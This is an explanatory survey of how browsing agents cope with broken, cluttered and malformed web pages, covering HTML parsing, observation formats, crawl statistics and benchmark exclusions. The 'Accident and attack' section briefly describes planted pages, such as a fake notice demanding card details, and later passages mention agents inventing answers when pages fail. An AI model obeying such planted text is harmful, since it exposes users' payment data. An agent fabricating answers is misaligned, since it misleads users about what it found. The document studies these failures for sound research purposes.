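# Reliability of browsing agents on broken, cluttered and malformed web pages

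## How browsing agents read a page and how pages go wrong

A browsing agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them through a browser or a page-fetching tool. A user gives it a task, such as finding the price of a kettle and checking that it is in stock. The agent receives a description of the current page, chooses an action such as clicking a link or filling in a field, and then receives a description of the resulting page. It repeats this loop until it judges the task finished.

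Many of the pages a browsing agent visits are damaged. An error message appears where the product should be, debugging output has leaked into the text, banners hide the one line that matters, or the markup breaks the rules of HTML, the language of web pages. Here, a "corrupted page" is any page whose content is missing, incomplete, mixed with error output, buried in clutter or built from invalid markup, whatever the cause. People usually cope without thinking, by reloading, closing the banner or trying another site. Experiments are needed to show what agents extract from such pages, what they infer, what they trust, and whether training can make them recognise the damage and discount it. The results depend heavily on the form in which the agent receives the page, because a fault that is obvious in one form can be invisible in another.

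### From request to DOM

Suppose an agent opens the page for a kettle, the Alder K2, at an online shop (both invented). The browser sends a request to the shop's server over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and the server returns a three-digit status code and a body. Code 200 means success, 404 means that the server found nothing at that address, and 503 means that the service is temporarily unavailable. The body is usually HTML. Error responses have bodies too, and a typical 404 response contains a full page with the shop's logo, its menu and an apology. The code and the body may not match. Web engineers use the term "soft 404" for a response that has a success code but a body with a message that the content is missing.

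The browser next turns the HTML into the DOM, the tree of elements that all later steps depend on. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, the part of the HTML standard that governs this step, divides it into two stages. A tokenizer splits the stream of characters into tags, text and comments, and a tree builder assembles these into the DOM. When the parser reaches the end of a script, it may pause to run the script, which may write new markup into the stream or rearrange the tree built so far.

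After the last token, the browser marks the document "interactive", runs the scripts deferred until then, waits for images and other resources that delay loading, and marks the document "complete". A "complete" document can still lack content. Many online shops send a nearly empty page and use a script to request the price from a second address. That request can still be running, or can have failed, when the document is marked "complete", and an agent that reads the page at that moment finds a kettle without a price.

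### How parsers repair invalid markup

The standard covers all documents, "whether they are syntactically correct or not", and defines a repair for each parse error. For instance, the parser ignores a duplicate attribute and treats a stray `<` at the end of the file as text. The standard also allows a parser to stop at the first error, but according to Leanpub's *The HTML parser*, a book chapter by an editor of the standard, no browser does so. If the file ends in the middle of a tag, the parser drops that tag and closes any elements that are still open. If a page's transfer breaks off halfway, the result is therefore a well-formed tree that lacks the second half of the page, and no element in the tree marks the gap.

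Tables get the oddest treatment. Suppose the shop's template puts a paragraph directly between two table rows, where HTML does not allow one:

```
<table>
  <tr><td>Alder K2, new</td><td>$49</td></tr>
  <p>Refurbished:</p>
  <tr><td>Alder K2</td><td>$29</td></tr>
</table>
```

At the `<p>` tag the parser registers an error and switches on a procedure called foster parenting. The procedure changes the place of insertion: the new element goes into the table's parent, immediately in front of the table. The word "Refurbished:" follows it there, since the paragraph is now the open element. The next `<tr>` tag takes the parser back into the table. The browser ends up with this:

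```
<p>Refurbished:</p>
<table><tbody>
  <tr><td>Alder K2, new</td><td>$49</td></tr>
  <tr><td>Alder K2</td><td>$29</td></tr>
</tbody></table>
```

A label meant for the second row now appears above both rows. In a more extreme example from WHATWG, `A<table>B<tr>C</tr>D</table>` produces a single piece of text, "ABCD", before the table.

Every browser that follows the standard builds the same tree, so at least the distortion is predictable. Agents that fetch pages without a browser often rely on other parsers, which can build different trees from the same page. Beautiful Soup, a widely used Python library for extracting data from HTML, lets the programmer choose among several parsers. Its documentation compares them on the fragment `<a></p>`, a link tag followed by a stray end-of-paragraph tag. The lxml parser ignores the stray tag and wraps the link in `html` and `body` elements. The html5lib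 parser, which follows the standard, also adds these elements, along with an empty `head`, but it turns the stray tag into an empty paragraph inside the link. Python's built-in parser ignores the stray tag and adds no surrounding elements. According to the documentation, html5lib has the best claim to being correct, but all three results are legitimate.

Python's built-in parser leaves "Refurbished:" between the rows of the kettle table, where the template put it. It is cruder than the browser's parser, but here it happens to preserve the meaning that the browser loses.

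If the programmer doesn't name a parser, Beautiful Soup uses the best one installed, so the same script can build different trees on two computers. According to an older version of lxml's documentation page *BeautifulSoup Parser*, results for broken markup can also vary between versions of the same parser. An experiment on malformed HTML therefore tests a parser and a model together, and its result may not hold for an agent that uses the same model with a different parser.

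### What the agent receives

Software converts the page into an observation, and the model works from that rather than directly from the DOM. The observation may be HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot, extracted text or a mix of these.

HTML written out from the DOM keeps the most detail, including the order and nesting of elements, link addresses, hidden elements and, in some set-ups, layout, but it is long. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, ran agents on 330 tasks in workplace software and counted an average of 56,653 input tokens (the word fragments that models process) per step for HTML, compared with 6,720 for the accessibility tree. On public websites, Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, found that 42% of their raw DOM snapshots did not fit into the 128,000-token window of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Cutting the text off at the limit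 removes buttons and links at random and breaks the syntax, so agent software can corrupt a page that the server delivered intact.

The accessibility tree is a simplified tree of a page's text and controls, made for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. It gives each item a role and a name. The tree for one sample page in *TimeWarp* (2026) replaces nested HTML tags and attributes with lines such as a heading named "HomePage" and a link named "Preferences". *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field for a parcel's weight that took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree.

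Compression on this scale inevitably loses information. BrowserGym, a common framework for running agents, filters out nodes without accessible content and removes unnamed wrapper elements. *Region4Web* (2026) points out that this collapses grouped items into one flat list. On a shop's page, the wrapper may be the only thing linking a price to its product. The accessibility tree also depends on whether developers labelled their buttons and images, which is why *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) calls it "an artefact of developer diligence". Some agents also truncate the tree. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) cites an earlier web agent that limits it to a fixed number of tokens.

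A screenshot shows what a person would see, including a banner that covers the price, but omits link addresses and anything outside the visible area. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose a button further down, while an agent working from the DOM or the tree may find it at once. Invalid markup affects a screenshot only through the browser's repaired version of the page. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web tasks, supports screenshots, trees and both together, but reports its main results on screenshots to keep the platforms comparable.

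Text-only fetching drops the most information, including some that would reveal a fault. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *web fetch tool*, a successful result contains the address, content and retrieval time but no status code, and the content may be an outdated cached copy. The tool returns a single code, `url_not_accessible`, for HTTP errors. Google Cloud's *UrlContextResult* distinguishes success, error, paywall and unsafe content. An agent that receives only an "error" cannot tell whether to look for another source, as after a 404, or try again later, as after a 503. A soft 404 can pass as a success because the server returns a success code for it.

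Anthropic's tool also doesn't support pages that build their content with JavaScript. In tests described in *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, rhyannonjoy requested a long tutorial of this type and got back the title, a preview notice and the placeholder of a drop-down menu. The text returned by another request, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, ended in the middle of a navigation link, before the tutorial began. Under the HTML standard, a browser that runs scripts treats the contents of a `noscript` element as inert text, but a parser with scripting disabled turns them into ordinary page elements, so a request to enable JavaScript can become the most prominent sentence on the page.

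No single form of the page is best for every model. When Enomoto and colleagues switched agents from the accessibility tree to HTML, the success rate of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, rose from 55.8% to 73.3% at its high reasoning setting. The rate of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. The error logs suggest that the stronger models gained because the HTML included the stacking order of elements, so they less often tried to click something that another element covered. The small model seems to have done worse because it more often named elements that did not exist, a typical effect of long input. If the pattern holds, the models of late 2026 should gain more from full HTML than these did, and should lose more when a tool gives them only text.

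A page's structure also carries information. In Schiepanski and Piël's experiment, GPT-4o picked the right elements in 73% of cases when given a condensed but still nested DOM, and in 46% when given the same pages as flat text with the controls inserted.

*Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with missing HTML. The researchers took successful runs, deleted from one step the pieces of HTML that the agent had named as relevant, and let it continue. On the workplace tasks, agents often worked around the gap, but 81 of 321 sampled steps led to repeated failure. For these steps, the researchers then searched for the smallest deletion that still caused failure. In 80% of the 59 usable cases, it was a single item, such as one element's text or one attribute.

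### Five kinds of corruption

When it works properly, the invented kettle page shows the name, a price of $49, the words "In stock", a two-year warranty and some customer reviews. The user wants to know the price and whether the shop can deliver. The page can break in five ways, and in each case the agent has to work out which of these facts the damage affects.

*Error output in place of content.* The page shows only the shop's logo and the line "Something went wrong. Please try again later." The agent has learned nothing about the kettle and should not infer that it is sold out or discontinued. It should reload once or twice in case this is a transient failure, one that goes away after waiting or reloading. If the error persists, it should look for another source or tell the user that it could not find out. If the status code is 200, the agent should give the error text more weight than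 the code.

Error output can appear inside a page's content. For example, a product page may show the item's name, a price of $49 and that it is in stock, while the review panel contains "TypeError: cannot read properties of undefined" and a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the error). The agent should answer "$49, in stock" and treat the reviews as unavailable, because the trace concerns the shop's software and is not evidence that the price is wrong. An error in the price box itself does affect the answer. "$NaN" (short for "not a number") is not a price, and "$0.00" next to an error message probably isn't one either.

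*Clutter.* The page has all the correct content of the healthy page, plus a cookie notice, a newsletter form, a sponsored kettle at $39 and a row of accessories from $12. Such menus, footers, notices and advertisements are called boilerplate. The correct answer is still $49, and the typical mistake is to report the sponsored price. An agent that works from screenshots may also have to close the newsletter form before it can see the rest of the page.

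*Malformed markup.* In the table with the misplaced paragraph, an agent reading the browser's DOM finds "Refurbished:" above two prices, one of them in a row marked "new". The label cannot apply to both rows, so the browser's repair probably moved it out of the cheaper one. The agent can check by opening the refurbished model's own page. Most parse errors don't cause this problem, because the repair leaves the text where it was.

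*Partial loading.* The kettle's name and picture have loaded, but the price box still shows "Loading…" and the stock line is missing. Here too, the missing line doesn't indicate whether the kettle is in stock. An agent in a browser should wait and read the page again. Waiting doesn't help a text-only fetcher, because it never runs the script that would fill the box, so the agent has to switch to a browser or another source.

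Real pages mix these forms, and the boundaries between them depend partly on how the agent observes the page. A failed request for the price leaves an error message on one site and an endless "Loading…" on another. A cookie notice is harmless clutter in extracted text but blocks the page in a screenshot.

### Accident and attack

All five can happen without anyone wishing the agent harm, which distinguishes them from pages that an attacker has prepared. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, give the accidental case a formal measure, corruption robustness. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a set of tasks $x$ with goals $y$, and $\mathcal{C}$ a set of common corruptions. Each corruption $C$ can alter the state of the environment, what the agent observes, or what its actions bring about. In slightly simplified notation, corruption robustness is

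$$\mathbb{E}_{C \in \mathcal{C},\ (x,y) \in \mathcal{D}}\left[R(s_T = y \mid x, C)\right]$$

where $s_T$ is the final state and $R$ scores between 0 and 1 how far it meets the goal. In plain words: run every task under every corruption and average the success. The benchmark crosses nine corruptions with the tasks of OSWorld, an existing test of computer use, which makes 3,321 tasks in all. The corruptions come from desktop life, and only some of them, such as pop-ups, lost network connections and login demands, have close relatives on web pages. Even mild versions lowered success considerably. Because each corruption counts equally however rare it is in practice, the average compares agents well but does not predict how often one will fail on an ordinary day.

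Sun and colleagues contrast this with adversarial robustness, for which their formula keeps the environment unchanged and substitutes high-risk tasks, such as illegal acts or leaks of private data. That is narrower than the usual meaning, in which an opponent designs the input to make the agent fail. Accidental faults occur regardless of the agent's weaknesses, so an average over typical faults is informative. But an attacker looks for the worst case, and an agent with an excellent average can still fail every time on one carefully built page.

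The right response also differs. An agent should ignore a stray stack trace and believe the rest of the page, but it should distrust the whole page if it finds a planted notice that the session has expired and the visitor must re-enter a card number. The two can look much alike to an agent, so training it to ignore error messages could also lead it to ignore warning signs.

### Measuring the damage

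Researchers report the harm in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks on clean pages and 45% on corrupted ones. The percentage-point drop is 60 − 45 = 15 points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the clean rate, or 15 / 60 = 25%. Retention is the corrupted-page rate divided by the clean rate, or 45 / 60 = 75%, and always equals 100% minus the relative drop. A weaker agent that falls from 20% to 10% loses only 10 points, but its relative drop is 50%. It therefore looks more robust than the stronger agent in percentage points but less robust on the other two measures. When Enomoto and colleagues describe an HTML-pruning program as "retaining 84% of the original success rate", the figure is a retention, and the agent solved far fewer than 84% of its tasks.

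All of these numbers are uncertain because the tests are small. On 52 snapshots, Schiepanski and Piël measured a 5.8-point advantage for their condensed DOM over annotated screenshots, with a 95% confidence interval from −13.6 to +26.0 points. A test of that size could not reliably detect a page corruption that lowered an agent's score by five points.

A plain success rate does not distinguish an agent that reports a broken page from one that invents an answer. If an error page has replaced the only source of a kettle's price, no agent can complete the task, so both score zero.

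## What web crawls show about errors, clutter and invalid markup

Most figures on how often an agent would meet corrupted pages come from crawls, in which a program fetches a large set of web addresses and records what comes back. Two public crawls supply much of the data. Common Crawl, run by a nonprofit, releases an archive of roughly 2–3 billion addresses each month, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). HTTP Archive loads pages in a real browser and publishes a yearly report, the Web Almanac. Its July 2025 crawl covered 16.2 million websites that Chrome users had recently visited, according to the Web Almanac's *Methodology* (2025).

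Hantke and Stock (2022), in *HTML Violations and Where to Find Them*, found a line break inside a web address on 11% of popular sites. They also cite a 2017 measurement by Mike West, who found such an address in only 0.47% of page views in Chrome. The methods differ in several ways, but much of the gap is probably because Hantke and Stock counted a site if any one of up to 100 pages had the fault, while West counted how often people loaded such a page. Neither project set out to measure what agents encounter.

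### Missing pages and failed requests

The Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled just under a million pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023. When the researchers requested the pages in October and November 2023, 25% were gone. For 16% of the sample, the site still worked but the page did not, and for the other 9%, the whole domain had stopped working.

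In the Pew data, 38% of pages from 2013 had disappeared, compared with 15% of pages from 2022 and 8% of pages from 2023, most of which were only about half a year old. This matters when an agent opens an address from its training data rather than one it has just found through a search. The figures suggest that an 18-month-old address has roughly a 15% chance of being dead. The chance may be lower in practice, since models probably reproduce the addresses of well-known pages most reliably, and those pages may last longer.

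Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as dead if its domain no longer existed or if the server returned one of nine status codes, including 404, 500 and 503. They counted everything else as alive, including soft 404s, most timeouts and refusals such as code 403 ("forbidden"). This rule makes sense for a study of link rot, because a page that refuses a crawler may open normally for a person, but an agent that is refused still can't read the page. On the other hand, a 503 can be temporary, so some of the "dead" pages may have come back an hour later.

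The same study followed links from existing pages, which is closer to what an agent does when it clicks:

| Pages with the links (2023) | Links checked | Dead links | Pages with at least one dead link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 news pages | 7.1 million, external only | 5% | 23% |
| 500,000 US government pages | 4.2 million, mostly internal | 6% | 21% |
| 50,000 English Wikipedia articles | about 1 million references | 11% | 54% |

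These links can be many years old. The Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) gives more recent data on sites in active use, based on their responses to requests for robots.txt, a small file with instructions for crawlers. In July 2025, 1.0% of desktop sites timed out and 0.1% returned a server error, for a total of about 1.1%. Another 0.5% refused the request, and 13.3% returned a 404, usually just because the owner never created the file. Real pages probably time out or return server errors somewhat more often, because a product page takes more work to serve than a short text file.

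These figures all rely on status codes, so they miss soft 404s. A common test for a soft 404 requests an address on the same site that almost certainly doesn't exist, then compares the two responses. If they are nearly identical, the original page is probably an error page too. Error pages do get into crawl data as if they were content. The April 2014 release of Common Crawl contained many duplicate pages, and *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?* (2018) attributes nearly all of them to error pages that many addresses shared and to addresses that differed only in their query parameters. It gives no separate rate for the error pages.

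None of the crawls and surveys described here counts leaked stack traces or exposed debugging pages, so they give no sound estimate of how often an agent will encounter one. Such pages would be hard to count. A page with a stack trace may return a success code, so a crawler would have to search the text, and it would then also pick up programming tutorials and forums where people post stack traces on purpose. Many traces also appear only after a visitor submits a form or enters an unexpected value, which general crawlers rarely do.

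### Invalid markup

Most popular sites have some invalid HTML on their home pages. The French developer Théo Ducreux tried to check the home pages of the 5,000 most popular domains and managed to analyse 2,656. Techzine's *Nearly nine out of ten websites contain invalid HTML* reports that 87.2% of these had at least one error, and that there were 100,305 errors in total, or about 38 per page. Meiert (2025) found errors on the home pages of all 200 of the most visited websites, whereas one had been free of errors the year before. In an early test that Coding Horror's *It's a Malformed World* describes, Ian Hickson found syntax errors in 626,575 of 667,416 HTML files, or 94%.

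Such tests count a missing space as an error, along with an unclosed element that absorbs half the page. Hantke and Stock's study is more informative because it separates errors by type. They took one Common Crawl snapshot per year from 2015 to 2022 and checked up to 100 pages from each of 23,983 popular domains, 14.7 million pages in all. Their 20 checks cover only violations that an attacker could exploit and leave out many other errors. The share of domains with at least one violation fell from 74% in 2015 to 68% in 2022.

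The most common violations were usually harmless. At some point in the eight years, 79% of domains had a missing space between two attributes of an element, and 75% had an element with the same attribute twice. The browser repairs both, and the page normally looks as its designer intended. There are exceptions. One page that Hantke and Stock found had this entry in a drop-down menu:

```
<option value='Cote d'Ivoire'>
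```

The apostrophe in "Cote d'Ivoire" ends the value early, so the browser records the country as "Cote d". A person reading the visible label would probably not notice, but an agent that reads the HTML finds a value that matches no country.

Forbidden elements in tables, the fault that displaced the word "Refurbished:" in the kettle example, appeared at least once on 40% of domains. In the example Hantke and Stock give, the misplaced element is a heading in the first row of a table used for layout, and the browser's repair barely changes how such a page looks. The damage is serious only if the text belongs to a particular row further down. Hantke and Stock did not count those cases, so the 40% figure does not measure how many sites mislabel their prices.

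Errors that can disrupt the rest of a page were much rarer. If a page opens a multi-line text box and never closes it, the parser treats everything after it as text inside the box. Hantke and Stock found this on 25 of the 23,983 domains in all eight years. An unclosed drop-down menu, which strips most of the markup from what follows, appeared on 65. They also estimate that automatic repairs that don't change how pages look could reduce the share of domains with violations in 2022 from 68% to 37%. The headline rates of invalid HTML are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent loses information, at least if it uses a standard browser.

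The Web Almanac found misplaced elements, such as images, in the head section of about 10% of pages in July 2025, although its wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the figure is a share of pages. The head holds information about the page, such as its title, and the browser ends it early when it reaches an element that doesn't belong there. In the Web Almanac's *Markup* (2024), the latest edition of that chapter, about 2% of pages lacked the opening declaration that makes browsers use modern layout rules. Neither fault normally removes any visible text.

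Missing labels may cause agents more trouble than invalid syntax. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, tests the home pages of the top million websites each year, after their scripts have run. In February 2025, 48.2% of these pages had a form field without a proper label, 45.4% had an empty link and 29.6% had an empty button. All three problems can occur in valid HTML. An agent that works from the accessibility tree may receive a button with no name and have to guess its purpose from the surrounding elements. Shopping sites averaged 71 detected accessibility errors per home page, compared with 51 for the whole sample.

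The overall average rose to 56.1 errors in 2026, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026). *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) reports that 51% of home pages had unlabelled form fields that year. Many of the errors, however, make no difference to an agent that reads text. Low contrast between text and background, for example, affected 83.9% of home pages in 2026.

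### Clutter

Clutter is harder to count than invalid markup, and the available figures are indirect, because no validator can separate a page's main content from everything around it. The Web Almanac's methodology gives intrusive pop-up dialogs as an example of something difficult to measure.

The most familiar measure of clutter is page weight, the total amount of data that a browser downloads for a page. In July 2025 the median home page weighed 2.86 MB on desktop and 2.56 MB on mobile, according to the Web Almanac's *Page Weight*, although the same chapter elsewhere gives the mobile figure as 2,362 KB. Inner pages were lighter, at about 2 MB on desktop and 1.8 MB on mobile. These totals are a poor guide to how much a model has to read, because the median desktop home page used 1,058 KB of images and 697 KB of JavaScript but only 22 KB of HTML.

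The HTML figure measures data sent over the network. Most servers compress HTML before sending it, so the text that reaches a model can be several times longer. In 2024, servers sent at least 147 KB of HTML for a tenth of pages and 6 KB or less for another tenth. A test on a handful of typical pages can easily miss the ones that overflow a model's input limit.

The number of elements is a somewhat better measure of how much an agent must sort through. In WebAIM's sample, the average home page had 1,257 elements in February 2025. Lancaster and Cutmore put the 2026 figure at 1,437, a rise of 14%. The Web Almanac found a median of only 594 on mobile pages in 2024. These figures aren't directly comparable, because WebAIM gives an average for popular home pages, which a few very large pages can raise, while the Web Almanac gives a median and includes inner pages. Popular sites also tend to have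 more complex pages. In 2025, the top 100,000 home pages in WebAIM's sample averaged 1,465 elements, compared with 1,014 for the bottom 100,000.

Much of the clutter comes from other companies. The Web Almanac's *Third Parties* counts content that a page loads from a site other than the one the user visited, such as advertisements, tracking scripts, fonts and embedded videos. At least 90% of pages had some in July 2025. The median desktop page made 83 requests for third-party content, and the median among the 1,000 most popular sites was 129. Some of these requests load nothing visible, so the number overstates what an agent sees. But each request can fail separately and leave the page partially loaded.

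### What the crawls miss

Some sites treat crawlers differently from people. Ducreux had to leave out 2,344 of his 5,000 domains, some because they blocked automated requests and others because they had no ordinary home page. Chapekis and colleagues tried to get around blocks by repeating failed requests with randomised browser headers, which identify the browser to the site. HTTP Archive runs its tests from data centres in the United States, logged out and with an empty cache, so it probably misses many cookie notices that sites show only to European visitors. An agent that runs in a data centre may be treated like a crawler, while one that works in a user's own logged-in browser may receive quite different pages.

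The samples also leave out some of the pages that matter most here. WebAIM excludes pages that return errors and pages with fewer than ten elements, so its averages describe only pages that loaded. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and does not log in, which keeps private account pages and much of Facebook out of its archive. It also stores the HTML as the server sent it, before any scripts run, so it cannot show a price box that stays on "Loading…" after a failed request. In July 2021, Hantke and Stock did a smaller check of content that scripts had added to pages on the top 1,000 sites, and found at least one violation in that content on more than 60% of the sites. This supports their results on invalid markup, but it doesn't measure how often the content fails to load.

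Several surveys cover only home pages, where agents probably do little of their work. A shopping task, for example, mostly involves search results, product pages and a checkout. Home pages are heavier than inner pages but may get more attention from developers, so these surveys could overstate or understate the problems agents meet. They also count every page equally, regardless of how many people visit it.

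Changes over time can also be misleading. In the Pew study, 26% of pages from 2017 had vanished, compared with 32% of pages from 2019. The 2019 pages had less time to disappear, so the two crawls probably collected different mixtures of pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* points out that Common Crawl's own statistics describe what each release contains but don't model what the crawler is sampling from.

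### The chance of meeting a failure

An agent may load dozens of pages in one task, so even a low failure rate can matter. Suppose that each page load fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ loads succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the agent meets at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

No crawl measures $p$ for the pages that agents actually open, but the figures above give a plausible range:

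| Measured share used as $p$ | 5 loads | 10 loads | 20 loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (timeouts and server errors for robots.txt) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% (dead links on news pages) | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 6% (dead links on government pages) | 27% | 46% | 71% |
| 11% (dead Wikipedia references) | 44% | 69% | 90% |

An agent that starts from a search engine should meet fewer dead pages than one following old links, because search engines remove many of them. But the table leaves out soft 404s, blocks and content that fails to load, all of which would raise the numbers. A failure rate of a few percent per load seems a reasonable working assumption for ordinary browsing, which gives a task of 20 loads roughly an even chance of at least one failure.

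Failures are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. When a shop's server goes down, every page on the site fails together. In the Pew sample, 9 of the 25 percentage points of vanished pages came from domains that had stopped working altogether. The median news page had 20 external links, and the researchers checked half of all links, or about ten on such a page. If 5% of links were dead and spread at random, about 40% of pages with ten checked links would have at least one dead link. The actual share across all news pages was 23%, which suggests that dead links cluster on certain pages. The comparison is rough because pages differ in their number of links. The same calculation for government pages gives 27%, compared with a measured 21%. It doesn't work for Wikipedia because the median article has four reference links but the average is about 20.

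When page-load failures cluster by site, fewer tasks have any failure, but the affected tasks have more of them. If a task makes 20 page loads and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, 64% of tasks have at least one failure, and those tasks average about 1.6. If the loads are instead spread evenly over four sites, and each site has an independent 5% chance of failing completely and otherwise works, the share of tasks with any failure falls to $1-0.95^4$, or 19%, but those tasks average more than five failed loads. If all 20 loads are on one such site, only 5% of tasks have a failure, but every load in those tasks fails.

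Real sites fall somewhere in between. Suppose that whole-site failures make up the same share of the 5% as they did of the vanished pages in the Pew study, which is 36%. About 1.8% of sites are then completely down, and about 3.3% of pages fail on the sites that work. For 20 loads over four sites, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(0.982)^4(0.967)^{20} \approx 52\%.$$

More generally, if sites have different failure rates $p_i$ with an average of $\bar{p}$, and an agent makes all $n$ loads on a single randomly chosen site, then

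$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^n.$$

The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of single-site tasks that meet a failure.

The task also determines how an agent can respond to a broken site. An agent that compares kettle prices across 20 shops will quite often find one broken, but it can leave that shop out and tell the user. An agent that has to order from one particular shop will meet a broken site less often, but when it does, it may only be able to wait or report that it could not place the order.

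## What standard benchmarks leave out and what agents meet on live sites

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how an agent copes with a broken site, because most benchmark designers exclude such sites. Some build their own websites, which rarely fail, and others use real websites but drop the ones that block agents. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHeal*, call the result an "Idealized Reachability Assumption", meaning that the page a task needs is always available and working.

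### Which benchmarks can contain a broken page

| Benchmark | What the agent works on | Can a page break during a test? |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 tasks on copies of 5 websites, which testers host themselves | Only if the testers' set-up fails |
| REAL | Simulations of real websites | Only if the simulation fails |
| Mind2Web | Recordings of real pages | No, but parts of a site may be missing |
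| WebVoyager | 643 tasks on 15 live websites | Yes |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 live websites | Yes |
| BrowserArena | Tasks that paid participants make up, on the open web | Yes |
| BrowseComp | Hard research questions, on the open web | Yes |

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *StressWeb* that REAL's simulated sites behave the same way every time, so researchers can isolate the agent's own errors. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) went further with MiniWeb, a set of 65 invented websites. They reviewed every site and fixed it until it supported the actions that the tasks needed. An agent could get a perfect score on such a benchmark without seeing an error page.

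Mind2Web tests agents on recorded pages and counts any deviation from the recorded path as a failure, according to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026). If a recording lacks some content, an agent that sensibly looks for it elsewhere is therefore marked as failing.

BrowseComp's questions can take people several hours of browsing to answer, and its graders check the final answer against a reference answer. A dead page need not lower the agent's score if the same fact appears on another site. But if the only page with the fact disappears, the question becomes impossible to answer, and the score alone would not show whether the page was missing or the agent's search had failed.

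Recent scores on these benchmarks are hard to compare. In October 2026, Pham-Dinh and colleagues reported 36.4% on WebArena-Lite, a 154-task version of WebArena, 65.5% on part of WebVoyager and 33.9% on part of Online-Mind2Web. Their agent used a model with only 4 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 can probably do much better. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven WebVoyager results, the highest of which is 90.5%, for an earlier Google agent called Project Mariner. That result excludes an unknown number of tasks that Google considered obsolete.

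### How testers remove broken sites

WebVoyager's designers tried to avoid sites with CAPTCHAs, which test whether a visitor is human, but this has become difficult. Akkil and colleagues point out that two of the benchmark's sites, Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, now sometimes show CAPTCHAs or block visitors that look automated.

Later testers have handled such blocks in different ways. Akkil and colleagues compared eleven results, of which three count blocks and outages as failures and eight have no stated rule. Of the eleven, four cover all 643 tasks, three leave out a stated number (3, 8 and 55), three leave out an unstated number, and one gives no task count. The developers of Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, described the 55 tasks they left out as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues found that many were merely difficult.

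Pham-Dinh and colleagues show most clearly how much this matters. They first removed 48 WebVoyager tasks that other research groups had treated as impossible. They then removed all 43 remaining Cambridge Dictionary tasks, because the site showed their browser a verification page on nearly every visit, and 16 tasks with outdated wording. One version of their agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the 536 tasks that were left.

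If testers remove a share $r$ of the tasks, the two scores are related by

$$s_{\text{all}} = (1-r)\,s_{\text{kept}} + r\,s_{\text{removed}}.$$

Here $r$ is 107/643, or about 17%, and the agent succeeded on 17 of the 107 removed tasks, or 16%. The same formula puts limits on scores from other studies. Browser Use scored 89% on 588 tasks. If it had failed all 55 missing tasks, it would have scored 81% on the full benchmark. An older agent, Agent-E, scored 73.2% on all 643 tasks with blocks counted as failures, so the missing tasks cannot explain the whole difference between the two. Grading may explain some of it, because Browser Use's developers rechecked by hand only the runs that their automatic grader had marked as failed or unknown, which left any runs wrongly marked as successful uncorrected.

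On Online-Mind2Web, Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded 20 tasks on nine sites that blocked the agent, and its score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%. These figures imply that the agent had solved about 4 of the 20, not far below its usual rate, perhaps because some of the sites blocked it only part of the time.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), who introduced Online-Mind2Web in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. They excluded tasks on sites with strong bot protection and promised to replace any that later became infeasible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FocusMem*, still had to leave out more tasks because of CAPTCHAs and human-verification pages. They kept 266 Online-Mind2Web tasks and 598 WebVoyager tasks, while Pham-Dinh and colleagues kept 280 and 536. The two studies were published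 within a few months of each other, but their scores on these benchmarks are based on different sets of tasks.

Removing blocked sites makes sense in a study of navigation, since testers learn little about it from a site that doesn't open. But removing them also excludes the cases where an agent has to recognise a fault and decide how to respond.

### What happens in live runs

Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran two versions of their agent on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, and their logs give a rough idea of how often agents run into verification pages. Their counts for blocked and unblocked sites add up to 36 of the 600 runs (6%) ending with the agent reporting a verification page or a refusal. The blocks were concentrated on a few sites, like the dead pages in the crawls. On WebVoyager, 93% of runs on Cambridge Dictionary ended this way, compared with at most 2.4% on any other site.

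The 6% could be too low for ordinary use because it leaves out runs in which the agent met a block and then found a way to continue or invented an answer. It could also be too high, because testing itself can trigger blocks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues saw more verification pages as the number of requests from one address rose, so they waited two minutes between runs on the same site. A person who sends an agent to one shop once a week may rarely be blocked.

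In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), ordinary people submitted tasks of their choice, watched recordings of two agents attempting each one, voted for the better agent and marked the steps that had gone wrong. The study produced 109 usable comparisons among five models from early 2025. The researchers used language models to sort the feedback into types of failure. Of the 218 pieces of feedback, 15 (6.9%) involved a failure at a CAPTCHA or other verification page, and 12 (5.5%) a failure to deal with a cookie notice. About 20 recorded a cookie notice that the agent handled successfully.

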